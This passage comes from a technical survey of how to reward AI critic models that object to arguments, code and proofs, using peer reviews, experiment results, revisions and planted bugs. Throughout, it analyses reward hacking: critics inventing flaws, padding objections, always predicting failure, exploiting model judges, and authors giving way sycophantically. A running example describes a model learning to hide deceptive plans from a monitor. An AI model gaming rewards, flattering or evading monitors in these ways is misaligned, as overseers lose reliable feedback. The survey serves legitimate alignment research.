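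The effect on training was clearer. The model with the fitted weights wrote long, repetitive reviews, since repeating the paper easily increases the overlap. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the reviews from the equal-weight model, but in one test about 47% of its sentences contained praise and only 27% contained criticism. Both models earned more than twice the average reward of human reviews. But the researchers measured success with the same reward they used in training and had no experts compare the reviews, so this result mainly shows that RL increased the reward.

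This reward doesn't depend on whether a criticism is true. A critic that padded Objection B to the monitoring proposal with an example and a suggestion would earn credit for three features. Rewarding a critic for matching real reviews has a related problem, because the critic learns whatever reviewers usually write. If reviewers often ask for another comparison whether or not it would change the conclusion, the critic will learn to ask for one too.

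Published reviews also leave out most of the reasoning behind an objection. *STRICTA* (2025) recorded more of it, collecting over 4,000 reasoning steps from about 40 biomedical experts who assessed just over 20 papers. That is far too few papers to train on, but a trainer could use such records to check whether a judge rejects objections for the same reasons experts do.

### How often reviewers disagree

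A reward based on reviews also depends on which reviewers happened to read the paper. NeurIPS measured this in 2021 by sending a random tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

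Given these figures, accept-or-reject decisions are a poor reward. A critic that perfectly reproduced one committee's decisions would disagree with the other committee on 23.0% of papers. A critic that rejected every paper would disagree with the committees about equally often, because they accepted only 22.7% of papers on average. Rewarding agreement with a committee's decisions would therefore give both critics about the same score, even though the second could reject every paper without reading it.

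Average scores contain more information. The two committees' final average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If each average is the paper's quality plus independent random error, quality accounts for about 59% of the variation and the choice of reviewers for the other 41%. "Quality" here means whatever reviewers tend to agree on, including any prejudices they share.

Random disagreement mostly averages out over a long training run, and much of the disagreement in 2021 was probably random. Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the senior reviewers responsible for the disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the reviewer said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the reviewer stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the reviewer think the other committee was right.

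Other disagreements matter more for a critic. Sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. If the reward came from the committee that missed the incorrect proof, a critic would get no reward for finding it. Ethics flags give a rough idea of how often two committees raise the same concern. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Combining several committees' objections would therefore give a fuller list of a paper's flaws, but also more spurious objections.

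Other years and conferences show similar noise. In 2014, NeurIPS ran a similar experiment on about 170 papers, and the committees disagreed on 25.9% of those they both reviewed (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public scores to estimate that two committees would disagree on 20–25% of ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025, with no clear trend. These estimates come from a statistical simulation and are probably too low, since the simulation gave 21.9% with four reviewers per committee, compared with 26.6% in the 2021 experiment once withdrawn papers were excluded.

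*APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models agree with each other more than human committees do. A trainer could use them to get a steadier reward, but the models may agree because they make the same mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

### Critics that predict results

Experiment results don't depend on reviewers' preferences. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained critics on the results of changes to machine learning programs. An AI agent repeatedly proposes a change to a program, writes the new version, runs an experiment to compare it with the old one, and keeps the better version. Because these experiments are expensive, a critic first reads short descriptions of both versions and predicts whether the new one will improve on the old one, tie with it or lose to it. A separate model writes the descriptions and leaves out the proposer's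 persuasive claims.

The researchers collected about 28,000 changes with known results. They fine-tuned the critics on example critiques of about 11,000 of them, then used RL on another 15,500, with a reward of +1 if a critique predicts the right outcome and −1 otherwise. The table shows how often critics were right on 1,500 test examples. The last column uses five outcomes, with improvements split into small, medium and big.

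| Critic | Right on three outcomes | Right on five outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training | 46.6% | 28.2% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, without special training | 41.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B after fine-tuning | 55.6% | 31.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B after fine-tuning and RL | 60.7% | 41.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B after fine-tuning and RL | 63.3% | 45.4% |

On the three-outcome task, the best critics may be only 2 to 5 points more accurate than a critic that always predicts an improvement. About 58% of the changes in the fine-tuning data were improvements, so such a critic would be right about 58% of the time if the test set has a similar mix. The five-outcome results are better evidence of skill, because the most common outcome there accounts for only about 28% of cases.

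The format of the critiques mattered. Bai and colleagues required the critic to compare the two versions on a fixed list of criteria before making its prediction. When they let the smaller critic reason freely instead, RL that rewarded only the prediction lowered its three-outcome accuracy from 54.6% to 40.3%. Its analyses also became shorter and relied on superficial shortcuts.

### A teacher that knows the result

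A single +1 or −1 carries very little information about which part of the critic's reasoning went wrong. Bai and colleagues therefore also used models that were given the result to produce more detailed training signals.

The researchers first did this when preparing the example critiques for fine-tuning. Gemini wrote eight critiques of each change without knowing the result, and at least one predicted it correctly for 44% of the changes. For another 32%, Gemini predicted the result correctly after a hint ruled out its most common wrong answer. For the remaining 24%, the researchers gave Gemini the result and had it write reasoning that led there.

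Those last critiques are explanations made up after the fact, and they may be wrong even though their conclusions are right. The other critiques have passed only a weak test, because random guessing among five possible outcomes would produce at least one correct prediction in eight attempts 83% of the time.

The second use comes while the agent works on a new task and gathers fresh results. One copy of the critic, the student, writes a critique without access to the experiment's results. Another copy, the teacher, receives the measured scores and the outcome. At each point in the student's critique, the teacher uses this information to compute the probability of each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token.

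Bai and colleagues tested this on four tasks, with the same number of experiments for each method. Averaged over the tasks, the quality of the agent's final programs was:

| How the critic learned during the task | 9B critic | 35B critic |
|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 54.2 | 52.8 |
| RL on its predictions | 54.7 | 52.9 |
| Learning from the teacher | 56.2 | 57.5 |

The teacher helped on all four tasks with both critics, though most of the larger critic's gain came from a single task. RL helped in only half the cases. One possible reason is that improvements become rarer as the program gets better, so a critic can earn a high reward by always predicting failure. Its predictions would be accurate but wouldn't help choose which idea to try next.

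One of the paper's examples concerns compressing a language model by storing its weights with less precision. The proposed change combined three adjustments to an existing method, and the compressed model's error measure fell by about 1%. The student had predicted a tie, on the grounds that one adjustment could cause numbers to overflow and that the new version discarded information needed to correct errors. The teacher's explanation was that the new version protected the most important parts of the model while keeping the error correction, and it cited the measured improvement. Bai and colleagues caution that this comparison does not validate the teacher's explanation.

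### Using the critic in place of experiments

The trained critics were useful even though they were often wrong. When the agent proposed 16 ideas at a time and tested only the one the critic chose, the average score over 11 areas of machine learning rose from 38.8 to 41.5 with the smaller critic. Using Gemini to choose gave 39.9. The largest gain was on language-model tasks, from 18.0 to 32.6, but the untrained 9B model scored almost the same there (32.5), so that gain can't be attributed to the critic's training.

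Bai and colleagues then used the critic as a judge to train the model that proposes ideas. The critic wrote 16 critiques of each idea. If at least 13 of them predicted the same outcome, that prediction determined the reward. Otherwise the researchers ran the experiment. Only 36.3% of ideas needed an experiment, so 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The average score of the 9B proposer was 18.8 before training, 19.6 after training with experiments alone and 25.2 after training with both experiments and the critic. For the 35B proposer, the scores were 18.7, 19.3 and 24.6.

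The critic's rewards were therefore good enough to make the extra training worthwhile. The comparison doesn't show that they were as good as rewards from experiments, because the two methods also differed in the number of training steps. On the test examples, sending the uncertain cases to an experiment caught about 70% of the critic's errors. The critic was confident in the other 30%, and in training such errors would enter the reward uncorrected.

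In another test, the researchers ran no experiments during training and used the critic as the only source of reward. The 35B proposer generally kept improving for up to 160 steps on the two tasks they examined, clustering and graph generation. Having the critic write more critiques of each idea helped a little, with not much benefit beyond 16.

This is encouraging, because real experiments measured the final performance and would have exposed a proposer that had only learned to score well with the critic. But the run lasted only 160 steps, and in the experiments on biased rubric judges by Wang and colleagues, some models began to exploit the judge only after several hundred. The neutral descriptions may also have helped by hiding the proposer's style from the critic. They would be harder to use for a philosophical argument, because a summary can easily remove a flaw in the reasoning or add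 one.

### What a result reveals about an objection

So far, results have been used to reward predictions, but a trainer of critics wants to reward sound objections, and a good result does not show that an objection was unsound. In the compression example, the student's claim that the new version threw away error-correcting information contradicts the description of the proposal, so a careful reader could reject it without any experiment. But the student's warning about overflow might be right despite the good result. The experiment measured only the combined effect of the changes, so overflow could have reduced accuracy while the other adjustments raised it by more.

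Bai and colleagues give another example, in which two critiques discuss a plan to train a neural network from scratch on a small set of medical scans. Both warn that the network may overfit, or learn peculiarities of the training scans that don't carry over to new ones. The first predicts that the plan will fail for this reason, and the second predicts that it will succeed because the benefits are larger. If the plan succeeds, the second critique earns +1 and the first −1, although they made the same objection.

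Bad results are just as hard to interpret. Suppose the monitoring proposal fails in a trial. A critic that predicted failure because of Objection A would earn the same reward as one that predicted it because of Objection B. The trial might also have failed because of a programming error that neither critic mentioned.

One result may be only weak evidence of whether an objection was sound. Suppose, for illustration, that an objection has a 50% chance of being sound, and that the idea it targets fails 60% of the time if the objection is sound and 40% of the time if it isn't. The chance that the objection was sound then rises to 60% if the idea fails and drops to 40% if it succeeds. Rewarding a critic based on this result would often penalize sound objections and reinforce unsound ones.

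Over thousands of results, a critic can still learn which objections tend to come before failures. Overfitting is a good candidate because the objection applies to many proposals. This works much less well for an objection to a specific step in one argument, because that objection may appear only once in the training data.

A more targeted experiment would change only the feature the critic objected to. In the compression example, the researchers could run the new version without the adjustment that might cause overflow. If the error fell further, that would support the objection. But Bai and colleagues sampled eight critiques of each idea during RL. If each critique contained three objections, testing them separately could take 24 extra experiments per idea.

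### Which proposals get a result

The changes in this study were unusually easy to test. Every task had an automatic score and a starting program that already ran. Gemini wrote the starting program if the benchmark did not supply one. The researchers left out changes that would not run. For the fine-tuning data, they tried 20 changes to each starting program and kept the program only if at least three changes improved it. The critics therefore learned mostly from workable changes to programs that still had room for improvement.

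A delayed result is a smaller obstacle than the lack of an agreed measure of success. If an idea takes five years to test, a trainer can give the critic proposals from six years ago and reward it for predicting what happened. The trainer has to check that the critic's training data did not include the results, and the old proposals need to be similar enough to new ones that what the critic learns still applies.

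Much conceptual writing on AI alignment offers no measure of success. The monitoring proposal suggests one, the share of transcripts that draw a flag, but using it would give the wrong reward. According to Objection A, the flag rate may fall because the model learns to hide its plans. If that happened, the experiment would count as a success, and the critic would lose reward for correctly predicting failure. The same problem affects any objection to the measure. Such objections are common in alignment research, where a central worry is that a system will look safe without being safe.

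Experiments on models with known deceptive aims would test part of Objection A, but only for today's models. An argument about what honesty requires, or about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe, may never lead to an experiment.

The proposals that do get results are also not a random sample, because researchers mostly test what is cheap and quick to measure. A critic trained on them could become good at predicting which small experiments will fail. That would help with planning research, but the critic would get little practice in noticing that an argument depends on an ambiguous word or that a safety metric can improve while the danger stays the same.

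## Rewarding an objection by the revision it produces

Few arguments lead to an experiment, but an author can revise any of them. A trainer can therefore pass each objection to the author, usually another language model, and reward the critic when the revision improves the argument. This requires judging whether the revision is an improvement, but not whether the position is true. An answer key is the most reliable way to judge improvement, so the clearest evidence on this method comes from mathematics, where answer keys are available.

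### When an answer key compares the versions

Xi and colleagues tried three versions of the reward on school maths problems. The table shows the critic's reward for each combination of first and second answers.

| Reward | Wrong, then right | Right both times | Right, then wrong | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct second answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Change in correctness | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
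| Correction bonus | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The correction bonus made the critic aggressive, while the other two rewards made it cautious. Under all three, fixing a wrong answer raises the reward by 1. Spoiling a right answer lowers it by 1 under the other two, but by only 0.2 under the correction bonus. If telling the author to start again is as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, this advice raises the expected reward under the correction bonus whenever the answer has more than a 17% chance of being wrong. Under the other two, that chance must exceed 50%.

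A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would avoid both faults, but none of these rewards directly measures that skill. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

Xi and colleagues' remedy was to train the critic in two stages of 500 steps each. The first stage rewarded only correct verdicts. The second also rewarded correct second answers from the author, and it penalized the critic for drifting from its first-stage version. The table compares this method with CTRL, an earlier one that bases the reward only on the revision. The critic and the author were both versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. MATH contains competition problems, and AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems.

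| Critic's training | MATH: second answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | AQuA: second answers correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic (first answers) | 36.9% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Revision reward only (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

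On MATH, the critic from the first stage gave far more accurate verdicts than the one from CTRL, but the author's second answers were no better. Knowing that an answer is wrong evidently doesn't make a critic good at explaining how to fix it, so a reward for accurate verdicts can't replace the revision reward.

A successful revision was also good evidence of a sound critique in this setting. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it assess 600 critiques that had led the author to correct a wrong answer. GPT-4o rated 93.3% of them as high quality. In 3.8% of the cases, the critique had misjudged the wrong answer, but the author corrected it anyway.

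They also tried the method on summaries of news articles, which have no answer key. A reward model (a model trained to predict which texts people prefer) scored each summary before and after revision, and the critic predicted that score instead of giving a verdict. The critic's average error fell from 2.77 points to 0.98, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. The revised summaries scored 20.81 on the reward model's own scale, compared with 19.94 with the untrained critic and 19.69 with no critic. Since the same reward model supplied the training signal and the final scores, these results mainly show that the critic learned what that model scores highly.

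### Authors who give way

The revision test also depends on how the author responds to criticism. If the author drops a correct claim whenever somebody questions it, a sound text gets worse for reasons that have little to do with the objection. *ReCrit* trains the author to avoid this, using fixed messages instead of a trained critic. The messages challenge the answer, ask for a check or express approval, and none of them points to a mistake.

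One test question is about what contributes most to population growth in a shrub that grows on moving sand dunes. The correct option is B, that the plants spread mainly by cloning themselves. The model first chose A, reasoning that survival usually matters most in harsh places, and switched to B after a request to check its work. The researchers call this a correction. The table also shows the other three cases for the same question.

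| Case | First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A (wrong) | B (right) | +1.0 |
| Robustness | B (right) | B (right) | +0.6 |
| Sycophancy | B (right) | A (wrong) | −1.0 |
| Boundary | A (wrong) | A (wrong) | −0.1 |

Changing a right first answer to a wrong one earns the author 1.6 less reward than keeping it, while correcting a wrong one earns 1.1 more than leaving it. The author should therefore change its answer only when it is fairly sure, which is the opposite of what the correction bonus encouraged. The penalty for staying wrong has to be small. Raising it from 0 to 0.1 increased corrections, but at 0.4 corrections fell sharply and the author abandoned more right answers.

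The researchers tested the method on chemistry, biology and earth science questions. These are the averages for a model with 9 billion parameters, as shares of all questions:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Correct after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for a correct final answer | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Four-case reward | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
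| Four-case reward and a second model that picks the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the author change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net benefit. The four-case reward increased corrections and reduced harmful changes. Adding the second model, which chooses between the answers in the exchange, increased both corrections and harmful changes. This setup had the highest accuracy in the table, but it also changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did.

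The author fixed about 8% of its answers after messages that contained no information about what was wrong. A simple revision reward would therefore give a critic credit for all of these corrections even if it wrote only "please check your reasoning".

### Three rewards when no answer key exists

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* addresses this problem on creative writing and research reports. Its critic and author both start as Qwen3-8B, and a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, is the judge. For each draft, the critic writes four critiques and the author revises the draft separately in response to each one. The researchers compared three ways of scoring the critiques:

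- The critique-quality reward is the average of six scores from 1 to 10. The judge sees the task, the draft and the critique, but no revision.
- The outcome reward is the 1, 0.5 or 0 that a judge gives the revision without seeing the critique.
- The joint reward, which the researchers call TAISCORE, is a single score from 1 to 10 from a judge that sees all of these texts. Before giving it, the judge rates whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness, whether the author followed it, whether the targeted part improved, and whether everything still fits the task.

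Suppose a critic raises Objection B to the monitoring proposal, that a smaller model can't understand a larger one. The author ignores it and instead answers Objection A well, by adding a second monitor whose flags never affect the reward. The outcome reward would be 1 because the proposal is better, but the joint reward should be low because the improvement doesn't address Objection B.

The researchers compared the trained critics by having the same author revise the same drafts with feedback from each. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks with its own model judge.

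| Feedback given to the author | Average gain |
|---|---|
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| General advice, the same for every draft | 1.01 |
| Critique from untrained gpt-oss-120b | 1.49 |
| Critic trained on critique quality | 1.90 |
| Critic trained on the outcome | 2.11 |
| Critic trained on the joint reward | 2.78 |

The joint reward did best. About a third of its gain would have happened without any critique, compared with nearly half for the outcome reward. The draft improved slightly even when the critique was of an unrelated text.

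The researchers then trained the author on drafts paired with revisions that a judge had preferred. The author trained on the joint-reward critic's revisions scored higher than those trained with the other two critics on all six measures of writing and research reports, though often by small margins. On WritingBench it scored 75.96, against 75.63 with the outcome reward and 75.18 with the critique-quality reward. Alternating between training the critic and training the author raised its score to 76.72. The researchers calculated the margins of error by generating the outputs three times, without repeating the training, so the 0.33-point lead over the outcome reward could partly be luck.

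Model judges produced all of these scores. Three students also compared texts for 50 of the WritingBench tasks without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the author trained with the joint reward to the untrained author on 42 tasks (3 losses, 5 ties) and to the author trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques on 35 tasks (7 losses, 7 ties). The students did not compare the three rewards, so the evidence that the joint reward is the best of them comes only from model judges.

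The researchers checked the judge behind the joint reward by having Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 of the same exchanges. When both models preferred one of two critiques of a draft, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time. This is reassuring about ordinary critiques, but the exchanges came from the original Qwen3-8B, which had not yet learned to exploit either judge.

### Agents that pay each other for help

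*Conversation for Non-verifiable Learning* (Sui and Hooi, 2026) replaces the separate judge with four copies of one model, each told to play a different role, such as a formalist or a sceptic. Each copy proposes a solution to the same problem. The copies then rank the solutions in pairs and criticise them. Each copy revises its own solution, and all four rank the revised versions.

A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the rankings into a score V for each solution. It chooses the scores so that the probability of solution a beating solution b is

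exp(V_a) / (exp(V_a) + exp(V_b)).

A critic's reward for its objections is the sum of max(0, V_final − V_initial) over all the solutions it criticised. Training also rewards the copies for writing solutions that rank highly and for agreeing with the majority in the final ranking. Training does not reward the initial ranking, because otherwise a copy could rank a solution low at first to make room for an apparent improvement.

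On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 70.5% to 87.1%. The same four-round conversation reached 78.8% when the reward was agreement with the majority's answer. Without the reward for objections, accuracy fell to 83.5%, so that reward seems to help. But all the tests used maths, science and programming problems with known answers. The training problems came from the same benchmarks, though the reward didn't use their answers. These results don't show that the method works for ethics or creative writing, which Sui and Hooi give as their motivation.

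A critic could also exploit this reward. If three copies criticise a solution and it moves up, all three earn the full amount, even if two of the objections were spurious. If it moves down, the critics lose nothing. A copy therefore never loses any of this reward by criticising another solution, so its best policy is to criticise every other solution.

A solution's score can also rise without the solution improving. The copies compare the original solutions with each other and the revised solutions with each other, but never a revision with its own original. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. So if one solution stays the same and the others get worse, its score rises relative to theirs, and its critics earn a reward even though it did not improve.

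Sui and Hooi expect the group to recognise bad objections, because an author can defend its solution before the final ranking. One of their worked examples shows how this can fail. The problem is to find the probability that a bug walking at random along the edges of a cube is back at its starting corner after exactly seven moves. The probability is zero, since the bug can return only after an even number of moves. One copy answered 91/729. Another suspected an error in the probabilities for moving between corners and asked about the corners two steps from the start. That was where the error lay, since two of the three edges from such a corner lead back towards the start, but the author insisted that only one does. The group believed the author, the author's score barely changed, and the critic earned nothing. Sui and Hooi present 91/729 as the correct answer and the exchange as a successful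 refusal to reward a false alarm.

In another example, a critic earns a large reward for persuading an author to change its answer to 5, although the equation in the problem, as printed, has no solution. These are only two exchanges, but they show that a group of models can agree that a revision is an improvement when it hasn't made any answer correct. A few lines of school mathematics were enough to find these errors, but a philosophical argument can't be checked that way.

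### The judge still has to compare two arguments

The joint reward still depends on a sound judge. If a judge wrongly believes that smaller models can't understand larger ones, it will accept Objection B as a real weakness and count a fluent reply to it as a repair.

Judging the revision as well as the objection helps more when the judge's mistakes about the two are independent. Suppose the judge accepts 30% of spurious objections and wrongly sees an improvement in 30% of the revisions they lead to. If these mistakes are independent, a spurious objection passes both tests 9% of the time. If both come from the same misconception, it passes 30% of the time, and judging the revision catches no additional spurious objections.

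The format of the comparison can also bias the result. For the outcome reward, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* always shows the judge the draft first and labels the other text as the revision. A judge biased toward revisions could give all four critiques of a draft a 1, leaving no difference in reward for training to use. Removing the labels and randomising the order would help. The researchers did both when selecting texts to train the author model.

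### Improvement for unrelated reasons

The joint reward has its clearest advantage in the case it was designed for, when the author improves a text while ignoring a bad objection. Comparing several critiques of the same draft already removes part of this problem, because every critique benefits equally from the author's general ability to improve a text. But chance still favours some of them. If four spurious objections have no effect, and each revision has a 60% chance of being judged better and a 40% chance of being judged worse, the four judgments will be split in about 84% of cases. Training would then reinforce some useless objections over others. These errors mostly cancel over a long run, but they slow the training down.

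The joint reward reduces this noise but does little about an author that follows bad advice. It may favour such an author, because following the critique raises the score. ReCrit's training could help if the author learned to reject unsound objections, but its reward can't be computed without an answer key that shows when the author was right to reject one.

The joint reward may also discourage a critic from reporting that it found no serious flaw. The judge should give high scores only to critiques that identify important problems and lead to their repair, and a report of "no serious flaw" can do neither. If such a report earns close to the minimum, the critic can score higher by claiming a flaw it hasn't found. The outcome reward penalizes such a report less, since an unchanged text should earn 0.5.

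### Objections that leave nothing to revise

Sometimes the right response to an objection is to give up the position. Suppose a critic shows that no kind of monitor could support the monitoring proposal's conclusion, because a model can stop planning deception in writing and still be dishonest. If the critic is right, adding a sentence won't repair the argument, and the author should withdraw the conclusion or propose something else. LMCA's raters would give such an objection a very high overall score because it refutes the position.

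The joint reward makes this problem worse. Its judge looks for "important, fixable issues" and a revision that follows the critique, and the author is told to return a full, improved text. A refutation the author can't act on will earn less than a request for an extra example. The critique-quality reward has a milder form of this bias, because one of its six criteria is whether the author can act on the critique.

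There is some evidence of this bias even in creative writing. In one comparison, critics with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters reviewed the same martial-arts story. The larger critic suggested connected changes to the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a rival, and the author made most of them. The judge rated the larger critic's critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but rated the author's success in following it much lower (3.50 against 8.75). Averaged over 1,000 tasks, the larger critic's feedback still led to slightly better revisions by the same author, so the researchers don't claim that small critics are better. But a reward that depends on whether the author follows the feedback will push a critic towards suggestions that are easy for the author to follow.

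Critics also adapt to the author they are trained with. A critic trained with Qwen3-8B as its author raised that model's WritingBench score by 3.63 points, while a critic trained with a much weaker author, Llama-3.2-3B, raised Qwen3-8B's score by 2.29. When training a critic of arguments, it is therefore important to use a capable author, and also to let that author withdraw its position. The trainer could let the author answer "this objection defeats my position" and have a judge score that reply. But an author that concedes too easily would make every objection look like a refutation, and the judge would have to assess the objection directly.

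### When the author only hedges

An author can also respond to an objection by claiming less. In reply to Objection A, the monitoring proposal's author could change "a model that has stopped planning deception is honest" to "a model that has stopped planning deception may be more likely to be honest". The new sentence is easier to defend, and a judge that looks for errors will probably prefer it. But if the author still recommends unsupervised work at the same flag rate, the plan is as dangerous as before.

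None of these studies measured how often judges reward this kind of hedging, so its importance for training is uncertain. The joint reward should catch some of it, because its judge has instructions not to reward superficial rewording, and "may be more likely" does not answer Objection A. It offers much less protection if the critic writes "the conclusion is overconfident", because the author can then add "may", which does what the critic asked and improves the targeted sentence. A critic could earn a good score this way on almost any text, since most arguments contain a claim that the author could soften.

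The trainer can't simply penalise weaker claims, because a good objection often shows that the author should be less confident. The trainer could more usefully ask the judge what the author now recommends and whether the revised argument supports it. In the monitoring example, "may be more likely to be honest" doesn't justify unsupervised work, so the revision would fail unless the author also changed the plan.

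## Critics trained on planted bugs and graded proofs

The rewards in the last few sections mostly depend on somebody's opinion of an objection or a revision. A trainer can rely less on opinion by choosing texts whose flaws are known, either because somebody planted them or because an expert has graded the text. The critic still writes its objections in prose, so a judge has to decide whether they describe the known flaw, but this is a narrower question than whether an objection is any good. Researchers have tried this approach most thoroughly on code and mathematical proofs.

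### How a planted bug becomes a reward

McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors could test each bug on an existing critic model, and the researchers told them to check that the model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably subtler.

Each contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

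- whether it pointed out the planted bug
- whether it missed any other severe problem
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained a fake problem
- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, compared with the other three

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall rankings, then used RL to train the critic, CriticGPT, to score highly with that model. The reward has no separate term for catching the planted bug. Planting bugs still helps because a contractor who knows about a bug can easily tell which critiques caught it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 replaced the human raters in that comparison.

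Knowing about one bug doesn't settle whether the rest of a critique is right. In one of the paper's examples, a program is meant to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checks whether the file's address begins with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, as "/safedir2" would. It also warned that opening files only for reading ignores people who want to write to them and could create vulnerabilities. Nobody had asked for a program that could write to files, and McAleese and colleagues say the critic overstated its other complaints about this program. A contractor who had planted the first bug would still have to judge the second complaint unaided.

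### Catching more bugs by inventing some

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also to contain a false or trivial complaint. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. RL by itself made the critic cautious. It invented fewer bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques were sometimes less comprehensive on natural bugs.

McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable after training. Their search procedure generates 28 critiques of a program and picks the one with the highest value of

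reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

If an extra comment lowers the reward model's score by 0.2, it improves the total when λ is 0.3 but not when λ is 0.1. A larger λ therefore allows more doubtful objections. The researchers did not know which value would produce the best feedback for training a model, because testing each one would have required a separate, expensive round of data collection. People who edited the critic's output did better than the critic alone at any setting of λ. They removed some of its invented bugs, and their critiques were still far more comprehensive than those people wrote without help.

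A newer critic for research papers seems to face the same trade-off. *PaperCritic* (2026) uses a reward with separate parts for the soundness of the critic's points, their substance and their coverage of the points in a review. On a set of legal texts, training raised recall (the share of expected points the critic found) from 15.0% to 37.3%, but precision (the share of its own points that counted as correct) only rose from 13.7% to 14.7%.

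### A trial on answers that were not code

McAleese and colleagues also ran their code critic on ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", mostly for tasks that did not involve code. Whenever the critic claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

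This is suggestive, but the two percentages are hard to compare. The 24% covers only answers the critic had criticized, and reviewers had just read the criticism. Nobody had planted a flaw in these answers, so some reviewers may have accepted a spurious objection. In the other 76% of cases, reviewers found no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially.

In another test, where the answers were known, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled many solutions to each problem to find wrong ones that would fool people, and they suspect that a single critique was too little effort to expose the bugs in those solutions.

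### Two rewards for one proof

A planted bug tells the judge what to look for. For the proofs in DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues only had scores from experts. Their remedy for critics that predict the right score but invent the errors is a second grader, which they call a meta-verifier. It reads the problem, the proof and the critic's analysis, and checks whether the stated errors exist and justify the score. The reward becomes

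R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the analysis follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. R_score is the earlier reward, 1 minus the distance between the predicted and the expert score. R_meta is the second grader's rating. It is 0 if every stated error is unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. It is 1 if all the stated errors are reasonable or there are none, but drops to 0.5 if the analysis is badly expressed or its score does not fit the stated errors.

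Here is an invented proof to try this on, meant to show that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every odd number n.

> n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). One of three consecutive numbers is divisible by 3. Since n is odd, n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, so their product is divisible by 4. The whole product is therefore divisible by 12, and hence by 24.

The last step is wrong, because 12 and 36 are divisible by 12 but not by 24. (The claim itself is true. One of any two consecutive even numbers is divisible by 4, so their product is divisible by 8.) Suppose the experts treat this as a critical gap and score the proof 0. Six possible analyses would then earn:

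| Critic's analysis | Predicted score | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 12 does not imply divisible by 24 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| n − 1 and n + 1 need not be even (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both of these objections | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The last step is wrong, but this is a minor slip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| No error named | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No error, and the proof is correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

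The false objection in the second row gets no reward because of the second grader. Without that grader, it would get as much reward as the true objection in the first row.

The last row is odder because the second grader is instructed to treat an analysis that reports no errors as reasonable, even if the proof has obvious ones. The second grader therefore never has to search the proof for errors the critic missed, and R_score penalises the critic for missing them.

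The fifth row gives the critic an honest option when a proof seems wrong but the critic can't identify the error. Let π be the critic's estimate of the chance that the proof deserves a 0, and assume for simplicity that it otherwise deserves a 1. Calling the proof correct earns 1 − π on average. A score of 0 with no stated error earns 0.5π, and a score of 0 with an invented error earns mπ, where m is the second grader's average rating of invented errors. With m = 0.3, inventing an error is never the best choice. With R_score alone, inventing an error would earn more than calling the proof correct whenever π is above one half.

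### How much the second grader helped

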